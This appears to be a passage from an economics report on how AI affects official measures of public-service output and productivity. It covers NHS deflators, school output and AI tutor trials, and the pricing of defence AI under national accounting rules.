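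To see why this held productivity down, suppose the NHS pays a GP practice £1 million in each of two successive years, and in the second an AI scribe allows it to give 10% more consultations with the same staff. The price of a consultation falls by 9%. If ONS divides the £1 million by that lower price, the practice's real inputs come to £1.1 million, so inputs and output both rise by 10% and productivity does not change. The new deflator instead follows the cost of a practice's staff, goods and equipment. If those costs are steady, inputs stay at £1 million and productivity rises by 10%. For this part of health care, the old quarterly method could have hidden productivity gains of any size from AI.

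ONS also smoothed out a shift since 2022 in spending on goods and services from the first quarter of the year to the last. The November revision came mainly from new national accounts data, which raised the output figures. ONS now puts healthcare productivity in 2025 at 5.3% below its 2019 level. Estimates of that shortfall have varied far more than the growth rates. According to Healthcare Management's *Healthcare productivity down 18.5% on pre-pandemic peak, ONS reveals*, ONS once put productivity 18.5% below its 2019 peak, in a comparison up to the quarter ending September 2024. It now puts 2024 as a whole at 6.3% below the 2019 average. Comparing a single quarter with a peak exaggerates a fall, but much of the difference must come from changes in data and methods.

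ONS publishes a 95% confidence interval of −3.6% to 5.7% around its estimate of 1.1% for 2025. It bases the interval on past gaps between its quarterly and annual figures, so the interval shows how far the estimate might move when the annual figure replaces it. For 2023, the quarterly method now shows inputs falling by 2.1% and output rising by 0.4%. The annual statistics, which use better data, show inputs rising by 0.2% and output by 2.2% before any adjustment for quality. The quarterly figures are lower for both inputs and output by similar amounts, so the two methods imply similar productivity growth, about 2.5% and 2.0%.

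The scribe in the Los Angeles trial could free perhaps 2.4% of a doctor's day. If every part of the NHS made the same gain in a single year, at no cost, and turned all of it into extra activity, the increase would be about a quarter of the interval's width. Spread over five years, it would add roughly half a percentage point a year, less than ONS's August revision to its 2024 figure.

### Two growth rates for the same year

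The government has set the NHS a target of raising productivity by 2% a year. Estimates of whether the NHS met it between April 2025 and March 2026 differ depending on who made them.

| April 2025 to March 2026 | Output | Inputs | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONS, August 2026 | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| ONS, November 2026 | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| NHS England, as of August 2026 | 3.4% | 0.0% | 3.4% |

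About two-thirds of the gap comes from inputs. ONS found that the NHS used nearly 2% more resources, while NHS England found no increase. NHS England takes its figures from hospitals' monthly financial returns. It excludes high-cost drugs because it cannot match them to any counted activity, and it also excludes redundancy payments and an estimate of the cost of treating private patients. ONS relies mainly on central government spending data and covers the whole UK, including GPs, dentists and medicines dispensed outside hospitals. Neither adjusts this year's figures for quality, so quality adjustment cannot explain the gap.

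Differences in coverage probably explain some of the gap, but not all of it. If NHS trusts in England account for two-thirds of the spending that ONS covers, and their productivity rose by 3.4%, then productivity in the remaining third would have had to fall by 5% for the total to rise by only 0.6%. That is hard to believe, because that third includes services whose productivity growth is zero by construction. Differences in data and deflators probably account for a good part of the gap.

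Both organisations describe their figures as under development, and ONS advises against comparing them directly. NHS England's figures vary widely between types of trust. In its October 2025 estimate, productivity rose by 7.8% in mental health services and 2.8% in acute and specialist hospitals but fell by 1.4% in community services, according to the health technology news site HTN. One ambulance service recorded a rise of 21.3%. Changes in how staff record their work can produce jumps like that, and AI may add to them. If an AI scribe records a patient's other illnesses more fully than a tired doctor would, the hospital may appear to be treating more complex cases, which have higher weights.

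NHS England intends to use its productivity figures to judge technology. Digital Health's *NHS productivity data to track trusts’ digital and tech adoption* describes plans for monthly statistics on how digital tools contribute to each trust's productivity, and cites evidence that waiting lists improved by 2.5% to 3% at trusts that had connected to all the main services in the NHS App. Well-run trusts may be quicker both to adopt an app and to shorten their waiting lists, which could explain the difference. NHS England could better test a tool's effect by introducing it at randomly chosen trusts several months before the others and comparing the two groups. It would still have to choose what to compare, which might be the number of appointments for an AI scribe. For breast-screening software, it might be the number of readings and the number of cancers found between screening rounds, neither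 of which is in NHS England's productivity measure.

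## Schools: remote lessons in 2020 and AI tutors now

A school's output can be hard to measure, even though it looks easier to count than a hospital's because nearly all of it is teaching. In spring 2020, schools in most rich countries sent pupils home but kept paying teachers, and statisticians had to decide how much teaching pupils were getting at home. Some put it at the normal amount and others at less than half. Statisticians will face the same decision with AI tutors, which can teach pupils with no teacher present.

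### How pupils become output

Education takes 16.3% of UK public service spending, second only to health care, according to ONS. ONS counts school pupils by attendance. It also counts young children in publicly funded nurseries and further education students up to age 19. In 2023 primary schools had 42.2% of the index's weight, secondary schools 36.9% and further education 7.6%. ONS leaves out universities because students pay a fee, which the UK Statistics Authority treats as a market price.

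ONS then adjusts the count for results, and its current method gives exam attainment by far the most weight. For secondary schools in England, it used pupils' average score across eight subjects at GCSE, the exams they sit at 16. For primary schools, it uses the share of pupils who reach the expected standard in reading, writing and maths. Well-being, measured by the share of pupils who say in a household survey that they feel happy about their school and schoolwork, has a weight of about 9%. In primary schools, a narrower gap in results between disadvantaged pupils and the rest also counts as better quality.

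Since a GCSE result reflects five years of secondary school, ONS credits a fifth of it to each of those years. The 2019 results, for example, changed the output figures as far back as 2015.

Unadjusted education output, the measure used in GDP, was 0.9% higher in 2023 than in 2019. The adjustments turn that rise into a 1.9% fall, because attainment had not fully recovered from the pandemic and well-being had declined.

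### What a remote lesson was worth

When schools closed in March 2020, a count of enrolled pupils would have shown no change in education output, while a count of pupils in classrooms would have shown almost none. ONS (2020) instead counted each pupil at home as a fraction of a pupil in class, based on three questions put to more than 6,400 teachers on 26 April through Teacher Tapp, a survey app. Primary teachers were working 71% of their normal hours and said that 40% of their pupils' learning depended on parents. ONS left out the parents' share because GDP excludes unpaid work in the home, so it multiplied 71% by the remaining 60% and counted each primary pupil at home as about 42% of a pupil in class. The figure for secondary pupils, who needed less help from parents, was 68%.

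The method failed in the autumn because teachers' hours no longer reflected how much teaching a pupil at home received. Schools had reopened, but teachers also had to teach pupils who were isolating, so they worked much longer hours than normal. ONS therefore asked teachers how much of the classroom material their remote pupils could cover. Teachers put it at about 56% in primary schools and 72% in secondary schools.

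ONS then asked teachers the same question about the spring. Their answers lowered the value of a remote lesson in that period too, which increased the estimated fall in education output between the first and second quarters of 2020 from 23.1% to 36.7%. In January 2021 primary teachers reported that remote material covered about 85% of what the class was doing, up from 55% in December. The share rose mainly because children in the classroom were now getting the remote lessons as well, so ONS changed the question again, asking for a comparison with a normal year.

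Statisticians in other countries made different choices. The figures below, which ONS published with the OECD in 2022, cover the whole education industry, including private schools.

| Country | What statisticians counted | Adjustment for remote lessons | Education output, second quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Pupils | Yes, including parents' help | −38.8% |
| Canada | Hours worked | No | −10.8% |
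| Norway | Staff employed | Yes, for a short period | −5.8% |
| Australia | Pupils | No | +0.2% |

Most of the gap came from the adjustment for remote lessons, rather than from the choice between counting pupils and counting teachers. Britain and Australia both counted pupils, but their results were 39 points apart. Canada counted the hours of teachers and other staff and still recorded a fall, because schools had laid off many support staff.

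Eurostat advised its members that output was roughly unchanged if all pupils were engaged in some way. That is hard to believe for the first weeks, when primary teachers in England were working 11 hours a week less than usual. The British figure is closer to the truth, but it depends on teachers' guesses, and one change to the question moved it by 13.6 percentage points.

### How much of Britain's deeper slump was measurement

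The same revision shows roughly how much education output affects GDP. ONS's *Doing our homework* (2021) reports that the new education estimates took another 0.5 percentage points off GDP in the second quarter and added 0.4 points in the third. If a 13.6-point fall in education output lowers GDP by half a point, the full 36.7% fall lowered it by about 1.3 points, out of a total fall of 19.5%. The UK's second-quarter fall in GDP was 9.5 points larger than Germany's. Even if Germany had recorded no change in education output, schools would explain only about a seventh of that gap.

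Health care also widened the gap, because British hospitals and GPs did much less routine work. According to the ONS, UK government spending on public services rose by 16% in cash terms between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2020, while the measured volume of those services fell by 9%. Their implied price therefore rose by about 27% in nine months. No other G7 country recorded anything similar. Excluding government consumption, the UK still had the largest fall in GDP in the G7, but by a smaller margin.

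The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces Britain's official economic forecasts, examined the question in its March 2021 paper *International comparisons of the economic impact of the pandemic*. It found that measurement explained a significant part of the gap, and that Britons' heavier spending on restaurants and recreation explained some more. But it concluded that the main cause was the epidemic itself, which was worse in Britain and led to longer and stricter lockdowns.

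Caldwell (2022), in *How different countries have measured the output of public services*, points out that countries that counted activity tended to record both the largest falls and the largest rebounds. Anyone who discounts the British slump of 2020 because of how output was measured should discount some of the recovery too.

### A lesson with no teacher

ONS stopped adjusting for remote lessons after June 2022. Suppose a secondary school now sends its pupils home one day a week to work with an AI tutor, which covers the usual material without help from parents or teachers. If the school records that day as absence, its measured output falls by 20%. ONS's first method from 2020 would also show a 20% fall, because it counts no output from a lesson that takes none of a teacher's time. A measure based on the question about material would show no change, because the pupils covered everything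 they would have covered in class.

ONS did not have to choose between these principles in 2020, because almost every remote lesson came from a teacher. With an AI tutor, the two principles give results that differ by a fifth of a school's output. The second principle is closer to the service the pupil receives, but besides covering material, a school looks after children while their parents work, and ONS counts that as part of the service.

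A pupil who uses an AI tutor in the classroom counts as one pupil, however the school teaches them. The ONS says its volume figures measure hours of teaching and do not change with teaching methods. They would rise if a school used AI to lengthen its day, because more hours of instruction count as more output.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials of AI tutors published in 2026 had very different results. The effects are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary.

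The largest gain came from a trial in Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports the results of testing a Gemini feature that guides pupils through a problem. The trial enrolled 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 48 maths classes. Teachers in half the classes were asked to use the feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks, about 12 hours in all. Maths scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

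The reported p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. Google was also testing its own product, although it registered its analysis plan in advance. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies pupils there normally gain only 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year. In a school system where pupils progress faster, the same gain would equal fewer months of progress.

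*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 Tennessee middle schools that used Khan Academy, an online learning site, with an AI tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy alone. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at a US university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

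### What the figures would record

None of these effects would show up in the GDP of the country where it happened. The trial in Sierra Leone changed neither the number of pupils nor teachers' pay, so the country's measured education output would stay the same whichever of the two its statisticians count. In the US, where statisticians measure public schools by their inputs, the only change would come from the price of the software. If a school district that spends $15,000 a year on each pupil buys an AI tutor for an extra $30 per pupil, its recorded output rises by 0.2%, whether pupils learn a great deal, learn less than before or never log in.

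Britain's productivity statistics are the exception, because they include attainment. Suppose that the average GCSE grade, on a scale from 1 to 9, is 5, with a standard deviation of 2, and that AI tutors give every secondary pupil in the UK the Sierra Leone gain in maths. The average maths grade would rise by about half a grade, or 10.4%. If maths and English count equally and English does not change, attainment would rise by 5.2%. The table shows the result after applying the official weights, along with the same calculation for a loss of 0.37 SD. It leaves out the cost of the tutor.

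| Effect on maths scores | GDP, UK or US | Secondary school output, with quality | All education output, with quality | All public service output, with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.26 SD | 0 | +4.7% | +1.7% | +0.3% |
| −0.37 SD | 0 | −6.7% | −2.5% | −0.4% |

Public service productivity grew by an average of 0.7% a year in the decade to 2019, so a gain of 0.3% would be noticeable.

The result depends heavily on how ONS measures attainment. If scores follow a bell curve, the same gain would raise the share of pupils with at least grade 4 in maths, the standard pass, from 71.6% to about 80%, a rise of 11%. The share with at least grade 7, a high grade, would go from 23.9% to about 33%, a rise of 36%.

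The figures would also show the improvement too early. Suppose tutors arrive in 2028 and every year group that sits its exams from then on scores 10% higher. ONS credits a fifth of each result to each year of secondary school, so it would eventually record attainment 2% higher in 2024, 4% higher in 2025, and so on up to 10% in 2028. The UK Statistics Authority found the same flaw when pandemic results began to lower the figures for earlier years. ONS now overrides the formula for the year groups affected, and it would have to do the same for AI.

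### Grades that rise without learning

Measured output rises in step with attainment, so higher grades increase it even when pupils have learned no more. AI tools make such increases easy wherever pupils do graded work unsupervised. Suppose coursework is worth 20% of a course and pupils average 60 marks out of 100 overall. If chatbots raise the average coursework mark by 10 points, the overall average rises to 62 and measured output rises by 3.3%, although the pupils may have learned less.

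ONS has already dealt with one case of inflated grades. When the government cancelled exams during the pandemic, teachers decided pupils' GCSE grades, and the grades jumped. ONS did not use them because they would have overstated productivity. It first used estimates of how many months of learning pupils had lost, but these partly counted the same loss twice, since ONS had already reduced output for the missing lessons. It then adopted the National Reference Test, a short exam in English and maths that a sample of 16-year-olds in England sit each year. An AI tutor may help pupils prepare for the test, but they sit it under supervision, so they cannot use AI to write their answers.

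The test covers only two subjects and only England, though ONS has also used it for the other UK nations. For Scottish secondary schools, ONS went back to counting exam awards from the school year ending in 2024. ONS never used the test for further education, where its measure includes vocational qualifications, many of which depend on work that students do during the course. ONS also plans to review its use of the test for English schools once it has exam data it trusts.

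### How England's regulator sets grades

GCSE grades can also fail to rise when pupils learn more. The Education Act 2011 gave Ofqual, England's exams regulator, new powers to keep standards consistent from year to year. Exam boards set the marks needed for each grade using statistics, including how the same pupils did at the end of primary school, and expect the spread of grades to change little from one year to the next. If AI tutors taught every pupil more, the boards would tend to raise the marks needed for each grade, and the results would not show the gain.

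According to the UK Statistics Authority's 2025 review, something similar has already affected the productivity figures. The number of pupils with the highest grades rose between 1997 and 2010, but much more slowly between 2012 and 2024, after the rules changed. Education productivity therefore seemed to grow faster under Labour than under the Conservative-led governments that followed. The review calls this reading an unhelpful simplification, but it did not try to correct the figures.

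Ofqual can use the National Reference Test to tell whether pupils have improved in English and maths. The test repeats the same questions every year, so researchers can put pupils from different years on one scale. In maths, the share of pupils at grade 7 or above rose from 19.9% in 2017 to 23.9% in 2026, according to Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026). Ofqual judged the improvement genuine and told exam boards to set lower boundaries for grades 5 to 9 than they otherwise would have.

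Ofqual made no such adjustment in 2019, 2024 or 2025, although maths results in those years were also significantly higher than in 2017. In 2019 it thought pupils had got used to a new exam, and in 2024 and 2025 it wanted more evidence of a lasting trend. The share of pupils at grade 4 or above in English fell from 69.9% in 2017 to 66.1% in 2026, which is statistically significant, but Ofqual left the English boundaries alone because the decline was not steady enough. So if ONS returned to GCSE grades, a real gain or loss from AI tutors could take years to appear.

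The reference test is precise enough to detect a large effect. Its target margin of error is no more than 1.5 percentage points either way (Burge and Benson, *National Reference Test results digest 2026*, 2026), so a difference between two years has to be about 2 points to be distinguishable from chance. At grade 4, that is a gain of about 0.06 SD. A national gain of the size reported in Sierra Leone would be almost twice the nine-year improvement in maths at grade 7, which is about 0.14 SD. The test might not detect gains as small as those in Tennessee.

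The table shows what each way of measuring attainment would record in three cases. In the first, AI tutors raise learning by 5%. In the second, AI-written coursework raises grades by 5% but learning does not change. In the third, grades rise by 5% for the same reason but learning falls by 5%.

| What happens | Grades, with fixed boundaries | Grades, with a steady distribution | Supervised reference test |
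|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils learn 5% more | +5% | 0 | +5% |
| Pupils learn the same, but AI writes coursework | +5% | 0 | 0 |
| Pupils learn 5% less, but AI writes coursework | 0 | 0 | −5% |

Even the supervised test cannot show whether a gain came from the school. If parents pay for an AI tutor and their children do better, the subscription counts as household spending, but ONS's quality adjustment attributes the improvement to schools. The UK Statistics Authority raises the same problem with private tutors and books. AI tutors are likely to be much cheaper than human ones, so more families could buy them, and more of the improvement attributed to schools could come from elsewhere.

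## Defence contracts and the price of AI

Statisticians can count pupils, even if they disagree about how much each one learned. Nobody has found anything similar to count in defence, so Britain and the US measure its output entirely by its inputs. The recorded volume of defence therefore depends on the deflators statisticians apply to defence spending. They can deflate soldiers' pay using headcount and pay scales, but AI is much harder to deflate because the same money can buy a far better service a year later.

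### Two American contracts

On 16 June 2025 the US Department of Defense announced an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI's government subsidiary. The company was to build prototypes that applied its most capable models to military and administrative work. The department committed only about $2 million at signing.

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is further along. It uses AI to pick out possible targets in satellite and drone imagery and puts them on a shared map. The Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024, and a year later raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion.

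If the Army spent that whole amount evenly over five years, Maven would cost $260 million a year, or about 0.03% of a defence budget of roughly $850 billion. The department would have to spend $8.5 billion a year on AI to reach 1% of its budget. Neither announcement gave a unit price or a quantity. Statisticians can find out what the department spends, but they need other data to build a price index.

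### Ten times the AI, 9% more defence

Suppose AI does reach 1% of a ministry's costs. The next year the ministry spends the same amount on it, but the quality-adjusted price of AI has fallen by 90%. Nothing else changes. The same money now buys ten times as much AI, so the volume of the ministry's inputs is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09

Under the inputs-equals-outputs convention, defence output also rises by 9%. If statisticians deflate the AI spending by consumer prices, which rose 3%, the volume of AI falls slightly and defence output falls by 0.03%. In both cases the ministry has the same soldiers, ships and bases, and no one has measured whether the country is better defended.

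The 9% comes from a Laspeyres index, which values both years' quantities at the earlier year's prices. Britain and the EU countries use this index for real GDP. BEA uses a Fisher index, the geometric mean of the Laspeyres index and one that uses the later year's prices. A Törnqvist index, which is common in productivity research, weights the logarithm of each input's growth factor by the input's average share of spending over the two years. Here it gives exp(0.01 × ln 10), or 1.023, which is growth of 2.3%.

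| Change in the price of AI | Volume of AI | Defence output, Laspeyres | Defence output, Fisher | Defence output, Törnqvist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3%, in line with consumer prices | × 0.97 | −0.03% | −0.03% | −0.03% |
| −25%, like computer chips in a good year | × 1.33 | +0.3% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| −90% | × 10 | +9.0% | +4.9% | +2.3% |
| −94% | × 16.7 | +15.7% | +8.1% | +2.9% |

The choice of index formula hardly matters for ordinary price changes, but it matters more than almost anything else for very large ones, because a Laspeyres index values the ninth extra unit of AI at last year's price, although the ministry bought it only because the price had collapsed. Linking the index more often reduces the problem. If the price falls steadily through the year, linking a Laspeyres index every quarter lowers the 9% to 3.1%.

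The effect on GDP depends on where the AI comes from. If defence is 2% of GDP and a domestic company supplies the AI, a 9% rise in defence output adds about 0.2% to GDP. If a British ministry buys the AI from an American company, imports rise by the same volume and GDP does not change, provided statisticians use the same deflator for the import and the ministry's spending. If they use a fast-falling AI index for the spending and a general software index for the import, most of the 0.2% appears in British GDP although nobody in Britain produced it.

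If an insurer bought the same AI, GDP would rise only if the insurer sold more or better insurance. Statisticians measure an insurer's output separately from its inputs, so a larger volume of AI lowers the insurer's real value added and raises its supplier's by the same amount. Defence output has no separate measure, so cheaper AI automatically counts as more final output.

In a service whose output statisticians do count, the accurate deflator has the opposite effect on productivity. If AI is 1% of a hospital's costs and its price falls by 90% while the hospital's spending on it stays the same, the hospital's measured inputs rise by 9%. If it treats the same number of patients, its measured productivity falls by 8%. This is harsh but defensible, since the hospital has used ten times as much AI for the same output. The August 2026 revision to the NHS's deflators already showed that a change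 on the input side alone can move productivity figures.

So the quality-adjusted deflator is the right one for measuring inputs, and the error comes from using the volume of inputs as the measure of output. Deflating by consumer prices would give a more believable figure for defence output, but only because it would understate how much AI the ministry had bought.

### Why nobody measures better defence

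Applying the UK Statistics Authority's formula for preventive services to deterrence would require knowing how much an armed force lowers the probability of war, which no official evaluation could measure.

Much of what a defence ministry buys is also meant for a crisis that may never come. The UK Statistics Authority calls this latent capability and gives ammunition stores as an example. It suggests that statisticians might treat such reserves as a separate output, valued at cost, in the year the government pays for them, but it does not consider this a priority because such cases are few and small outside defence. A targeting system that the army licenses and tests but never uses in combat would count as output under that proposal, as it does now.

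### How statisticians price software and cloud services

BLS surveys American companies on the prices they charge and publishes producer price indexes for software publishing and for data processing and hosting, which includes cloud services. ONS runs a similar survey of the prices that British service companies charge each other. Both surveys work best for products sold to many customers in much the same form. For custom and in-house software, BEA has traditionally combined an index of packaged software prices with an index of programmers' pay and other costs. Brookings' *Counting AI* argues that such methods often miss improvements in AI because software deflators are generic and slow to change.

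Most price indexes follow the same products from one period to the next and leave out any that appear or disappear. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the 2025 SNA, explains that this fails for digital products because a new model is often much better than the one it replaces but costs about the same. An index that leaves out the switch to the new model in effect treats the two models as equally good value for money.

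Suppose a ministry pays £20 a month per user for an AI assistant, and the supplier switches it to a better model without changing the fee. A matched index shows no change in price. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how much buyers pay for each characteristic, such as speed or accuracy. If the regression shows that an assistant as good as the new one would have cost £32 last year, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 37.5% and the ministry is buying 60% more AI.

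The regression requires prices for many competing products at the same date and measurements of the characteristics that buyers care about. Statisticians can instead compare a product's price with and without a feature, or use the cost of adding the feature. All of these methods are poorly suited to defence AI because there are few buyers, secrecy limits what they disclose, and a negotiated price often covers engineers and support as well as software.

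The index also depends on how the ministry pays. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes two common arrangements. AI companies charge for access through a programming interface per million tokens (units of text about the length of a word), and they sell finished applications for a monthly or annual fee per seat. When a given level of performance gets cheaper, token prices reflect it quickly, but seat prices may not change, even if subscribers get the better model. Two ministries that use the same AI but pay for it differently could therefore record very different volumes of it.

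Counting tokens would avoid the need for a price index. The United Nations suggests something similar for telecommunications, where statisticians can count megabytes if the available price indexes miss improvements in quality. But AI models have been writing longer answers to the same questions, and counting tokens would record the extra words as more output.

To address these problems, Recommendation 11 of the UK Statistics Authority's 2025 review asks ONS to use new methods for technology deflators to better measure public service inputs and outputs. It says this will matter more as public services adopt AI and cloud computing, but it does not choose a method or set a deadline. The review also proposes deflating defence spending in finer detail, which would separate AI from other purchases. Carrying out both proposals would tend to increase recorded defence output, because the review keeps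 the convention that defence output equals inputs.

### Services, software and data

A ministry can rent AI, buy it, build it or receive it as part of a weapon. National accounts divide government spending into consumption, which covers running current services, and investment, which covers assets that last more than a year. An asset enters GDP as investment when the government acquires it. As the asset wears out or becomes obsolete, its depreciation counts as a cost of the service, and so as part of its output.

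| How the ministry gets AI | First recorded as | Later recorded as | Usual source of the volume figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-per-use access, or a subscription of less than a year | Consumption | Nothing further | Price index for software or cloud services |
| Software licence of more than a year | Investment | Depreciation | Price index for software |
| Software written by its own staff | Investment, at cost | Depreciation | Mostly the inputs used |
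| Data it collects and uses for more than a year | Investment, at cost (new in 2025) | Depreciation | The inputs used |
| AI built into a drone or a ship | Investment, as equipment | Depreciation | Price index for the equipment |

Small differences in contract terms can decide whether the accounts record renting or buying. For practical reasons, the United Nations draft counts a one-year licence that renews automatically as an asset. If a ministry has a long-term contract for a dedicated server in someone else's data centre and bears the operating risk, the accounts treat the ministry as the server's owner.

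The distinction affects when a fall in the price of AI reaches defence output. In the earlier example, the ministry rented its AI, so defence output rose by the full 9% in one year. Suppose instead that it buys software that lasts five years and replaces a fifth of it each year. In the first year after the price falls, it replaces a fifth of its software with ten times the volume. Depreciation rises to 2.8 times its former volume, which raises defence output by 1.8%. Output rises further as the ministry replaces the rest. The tenfold rise in purchases enters GDP at once as investment.

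Statisticians value software built in-house at what it costs to produce, and the United Nations says they must generally infer its volume from the inputs. They can assume that programmers' productivity does not change, assume that it grows as fast as in a similar activity, or use the price index of a related product, such as packaged software. AI coding tools make that choice much more important. Suppose a ministry needs 100 programmers one year to write a logistics program, and the next year 50 programmers with AI tools write an equally large one. Leaving aside the cost of the tools, measured real investment in software falls by half if statisticians assume constant productivity, and does not change if they assume that productivity doubled.

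The 2008 SNA counted databases as assets but not the data in them, and the 2025 edition counts both. A defence ministry's archive of satellite images may now be a fixed asset if the ministry uses the images for more than a year. Statisticians will usually value the archive at the cost of collecting, recording and organising the images. If the ministry assembles a dataset only to train one model and cannot use it again, statisticians may include the dataset's cost in the value of the model.

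The new treatment of data will raise GDP sooner for companies' data than for governments'. When a company spends £50 million on staff who build up its data, the new treatment adds £50 million of investment that the accounts previously left out. A ministry's £50 million was already in GDP as part of the cost of defence. It moves from consumption to investment, and GDP rises only in later years, when the data's depreciation counts as a further cost. Among the changes to assets, the UN Statistics Division expects the recognition of data to have one of the larger effects on GDP.

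The 2025 SNA treats AI systems as a special type of software and encourages countries to publish a separate figure for them within the software total. It classifies AI embedded in equipment as equipment, so that figure would miss the software inside an autonomous drone. The SNA also doesn't count a model's learning during use as investment. If analysts correct a targeting system's mistakes for two years and it becomes twice as accurate, neither investment nor the volume of software rises. The only adjustment statisticians may make is to assume a longer life for the software, which spreads its depreciation over more years.

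### A return on public capital

The 2025 SNA adds a return on public capital to government's costs, and statisticians need an interest rate to calculate it. The Inter-Secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Guidelines for estimating the net return to capital for non-market production* propose a default real rate of 2%, based on the cost of long-term government borrowing. Statisticians add the country's inflation target to get a nominal rate, which is 4% in a country with a 2% target. They then multiply the nominal rate by the value of the assets used in non-market production.

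Suppose a ministry pays £100 million for AI software that lasts five years and loses £20 million of value each year. Its value at the start of each year is £100 million, £80 million, £60 million, £40 million and £20 million, which add up to £300 million. A 4% annual return on these values comes to £12 million over the five years. Adding this return to the £100 million of depreciation makes defence output over the software's life £112 million instead of £100 million. The £100 million purchase is also counted as investment at the start.

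This makes the accounts for owned and rented software more alike. If a domestic company built the same software for £100 million and rented it to the ministry, its fees would have to cover depreciation and a return on its investment. With a 4% return, the company would record £100 million of investment and the ministry £112 million of consumption, the same totals as when the ministry owns the software. Under the 2008 rules, GDP was £12 million lower when the ministry owned it.

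For AI software, the return is small next to depreciation because the software does not last long, but it matters more for buildings. Over the life of a data centre building that lasts 50 years, a 4% return adds about as much as depreciation. The peak effect across government is also large. Harper (2024), in *Cost of capital for non-market producers*, estimates that US government depreciation is about 5% of the value of government's fixed assets. A 4% return would then equal about four-fifths of depreciation. For US general government in 2012, that would be about $350 billion, or 12% of its output.

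The rate is also a convention. Australia's official guidance on cost-benefit analysis uses a real rate of 7%, partly so that public projects compete on equal terms with private ones. The Inter-Secretariat Working Group on National Accounts acknowledges that its default may be too low for some countries, and allows them to choose another if they have good reason. The choice of rate does not affect government borrowing, because any extra output is matched by an equal rise in recorded consumption or investment.

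For software that a ministry writes itself, the IMF proposes also adding the return on capital to the value of the asset, in line with the 2025 SNA. The return changes GDP's level more than its growth. Statisticians calculate it in volume terms by applying the base year's rate of return to assets valued at base-year prices. If the ministry's stock of AI software grows tenfold because its price has collapsed, the real return on it grows tenfold too.

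### "AI GDP"

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper published in June, estimates the output of the whole American AI industry. It shows how much a fast-falling deflator can raise measured real output. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of a company whose output the estimates cover, but wrote the paper as an academic.

They use the characteristics of each type of chip and projections of data centres' power use to work out how many hours the chips ran, and they value those hours at rental prices. This gives nominal spending of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, a rise of over 140% each year. The amount of computing grew faster, by more than 200% a year, because newer chips do more computing per dollar.

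They then divide the computing equally between running models for users and developing new ones, since AI companies publish little about the split. For running models, they use prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to many companies' models. Each month they take the cheapest model at each level of performance and measure how its price per token has changed. That price fell by about 97% a year, but answers got 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of an answer fell by about 94% a year. For developing models, they use estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality falls by about two-thirds a year.

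AI output deflated in this way grew by more than 2,000% in both 2024 and 2025. Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP" by imagining that all the country's AI data centres and laboratories are on an island, which imports electricity and labour and sells AI services to everyone else. The island's GDP was about $250 billion in 2025 at current prices, and it grew by about 2,600% a year in real terms.

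At 2023 prices, that growth takes the island's output to $31 trillion in 2025, more than the roughly $29 trillion output of the entire US economy at the same prices. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so the figure cannot measure what it was worth. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that a benchmark gain may not bring an equal gain in economic value, and that people use powerful models for simple tasks. A ministry that needs 1,000 intelligence summaries a month may not need 10,000 when they become cheaper.

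A simple demand curve gives a rough estimate of what cheaper AI is worth to its buyer. Suppose the ministry spends the same amount on AI whatever its price. When the price falls by 90%, the ministry uses the first extra units for tasks worth nearly the old price and the last ones for tasks worth only a tenth of it. The total gain along the demand curve is ln 10, or about 2.3, times the amount spent. Since AI is 1% of costs, the gain is 2.3% of the ministry's budget, the same as the Törnqvist figure. The Laspeyres index's 9% would be right only if every extra unit were worth last year's price. Even 2.3% assumes that the ministry spends its AI budget where it does the most good.

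The 94% fall may also not apply to a defence ministry. Developers on OpenRouter can switch to the cheapest adequate model in minutes, but a ministry may have to wait for security approval or have a fixed contract with one supplier. If it pays the same fee for the same model all year, its price has not fallen.

Korinek and McKelvey regard most AI as an input into other products. They calculate that US GDP growth was understated by at most 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 points in 2025, far less than 2,000%. These upper bounds assume that improvements in AI pass fully into final products. Korinek and McKelvey treat this as an extreme case, but the inputs-equals-outputs convention makes the same assumption about the AI that a defence ministry buys.

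### Would an AI account show what government does with it?

ONS is planning a more conventional measure. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, sets out how ONS will bring together AI-related activity that is spread across many industries and products in the main accounts. The account will follow the same principles as GDP, and ONS has chosen the product categories it considers relevant to AI. It still has to settle what counts as AI, find the data, and decide how to treat AI whose owner, servers and users are in different countries.

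Existing statistics can easily miss spending because of how they classify companies. According to The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025*, the ONS's experimental figures for digital infrastructure leave out data centres owned by property companies, because the ONS classes those companies as real estate. The figures also leave out the value of data, for which Britain has no estimates yet.

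A thematic account could show government spending on AI if ONS broke down the use of AI products by industry. The United Nations recommends supply and use tables for digital products, which record who makes each product and who buys it. A table with a column for public administration and defence would show the AI that government buys as a service. It would probably miss AI built into office software or weapons and AI that civil servants use for free, and it would not show what the AI did.

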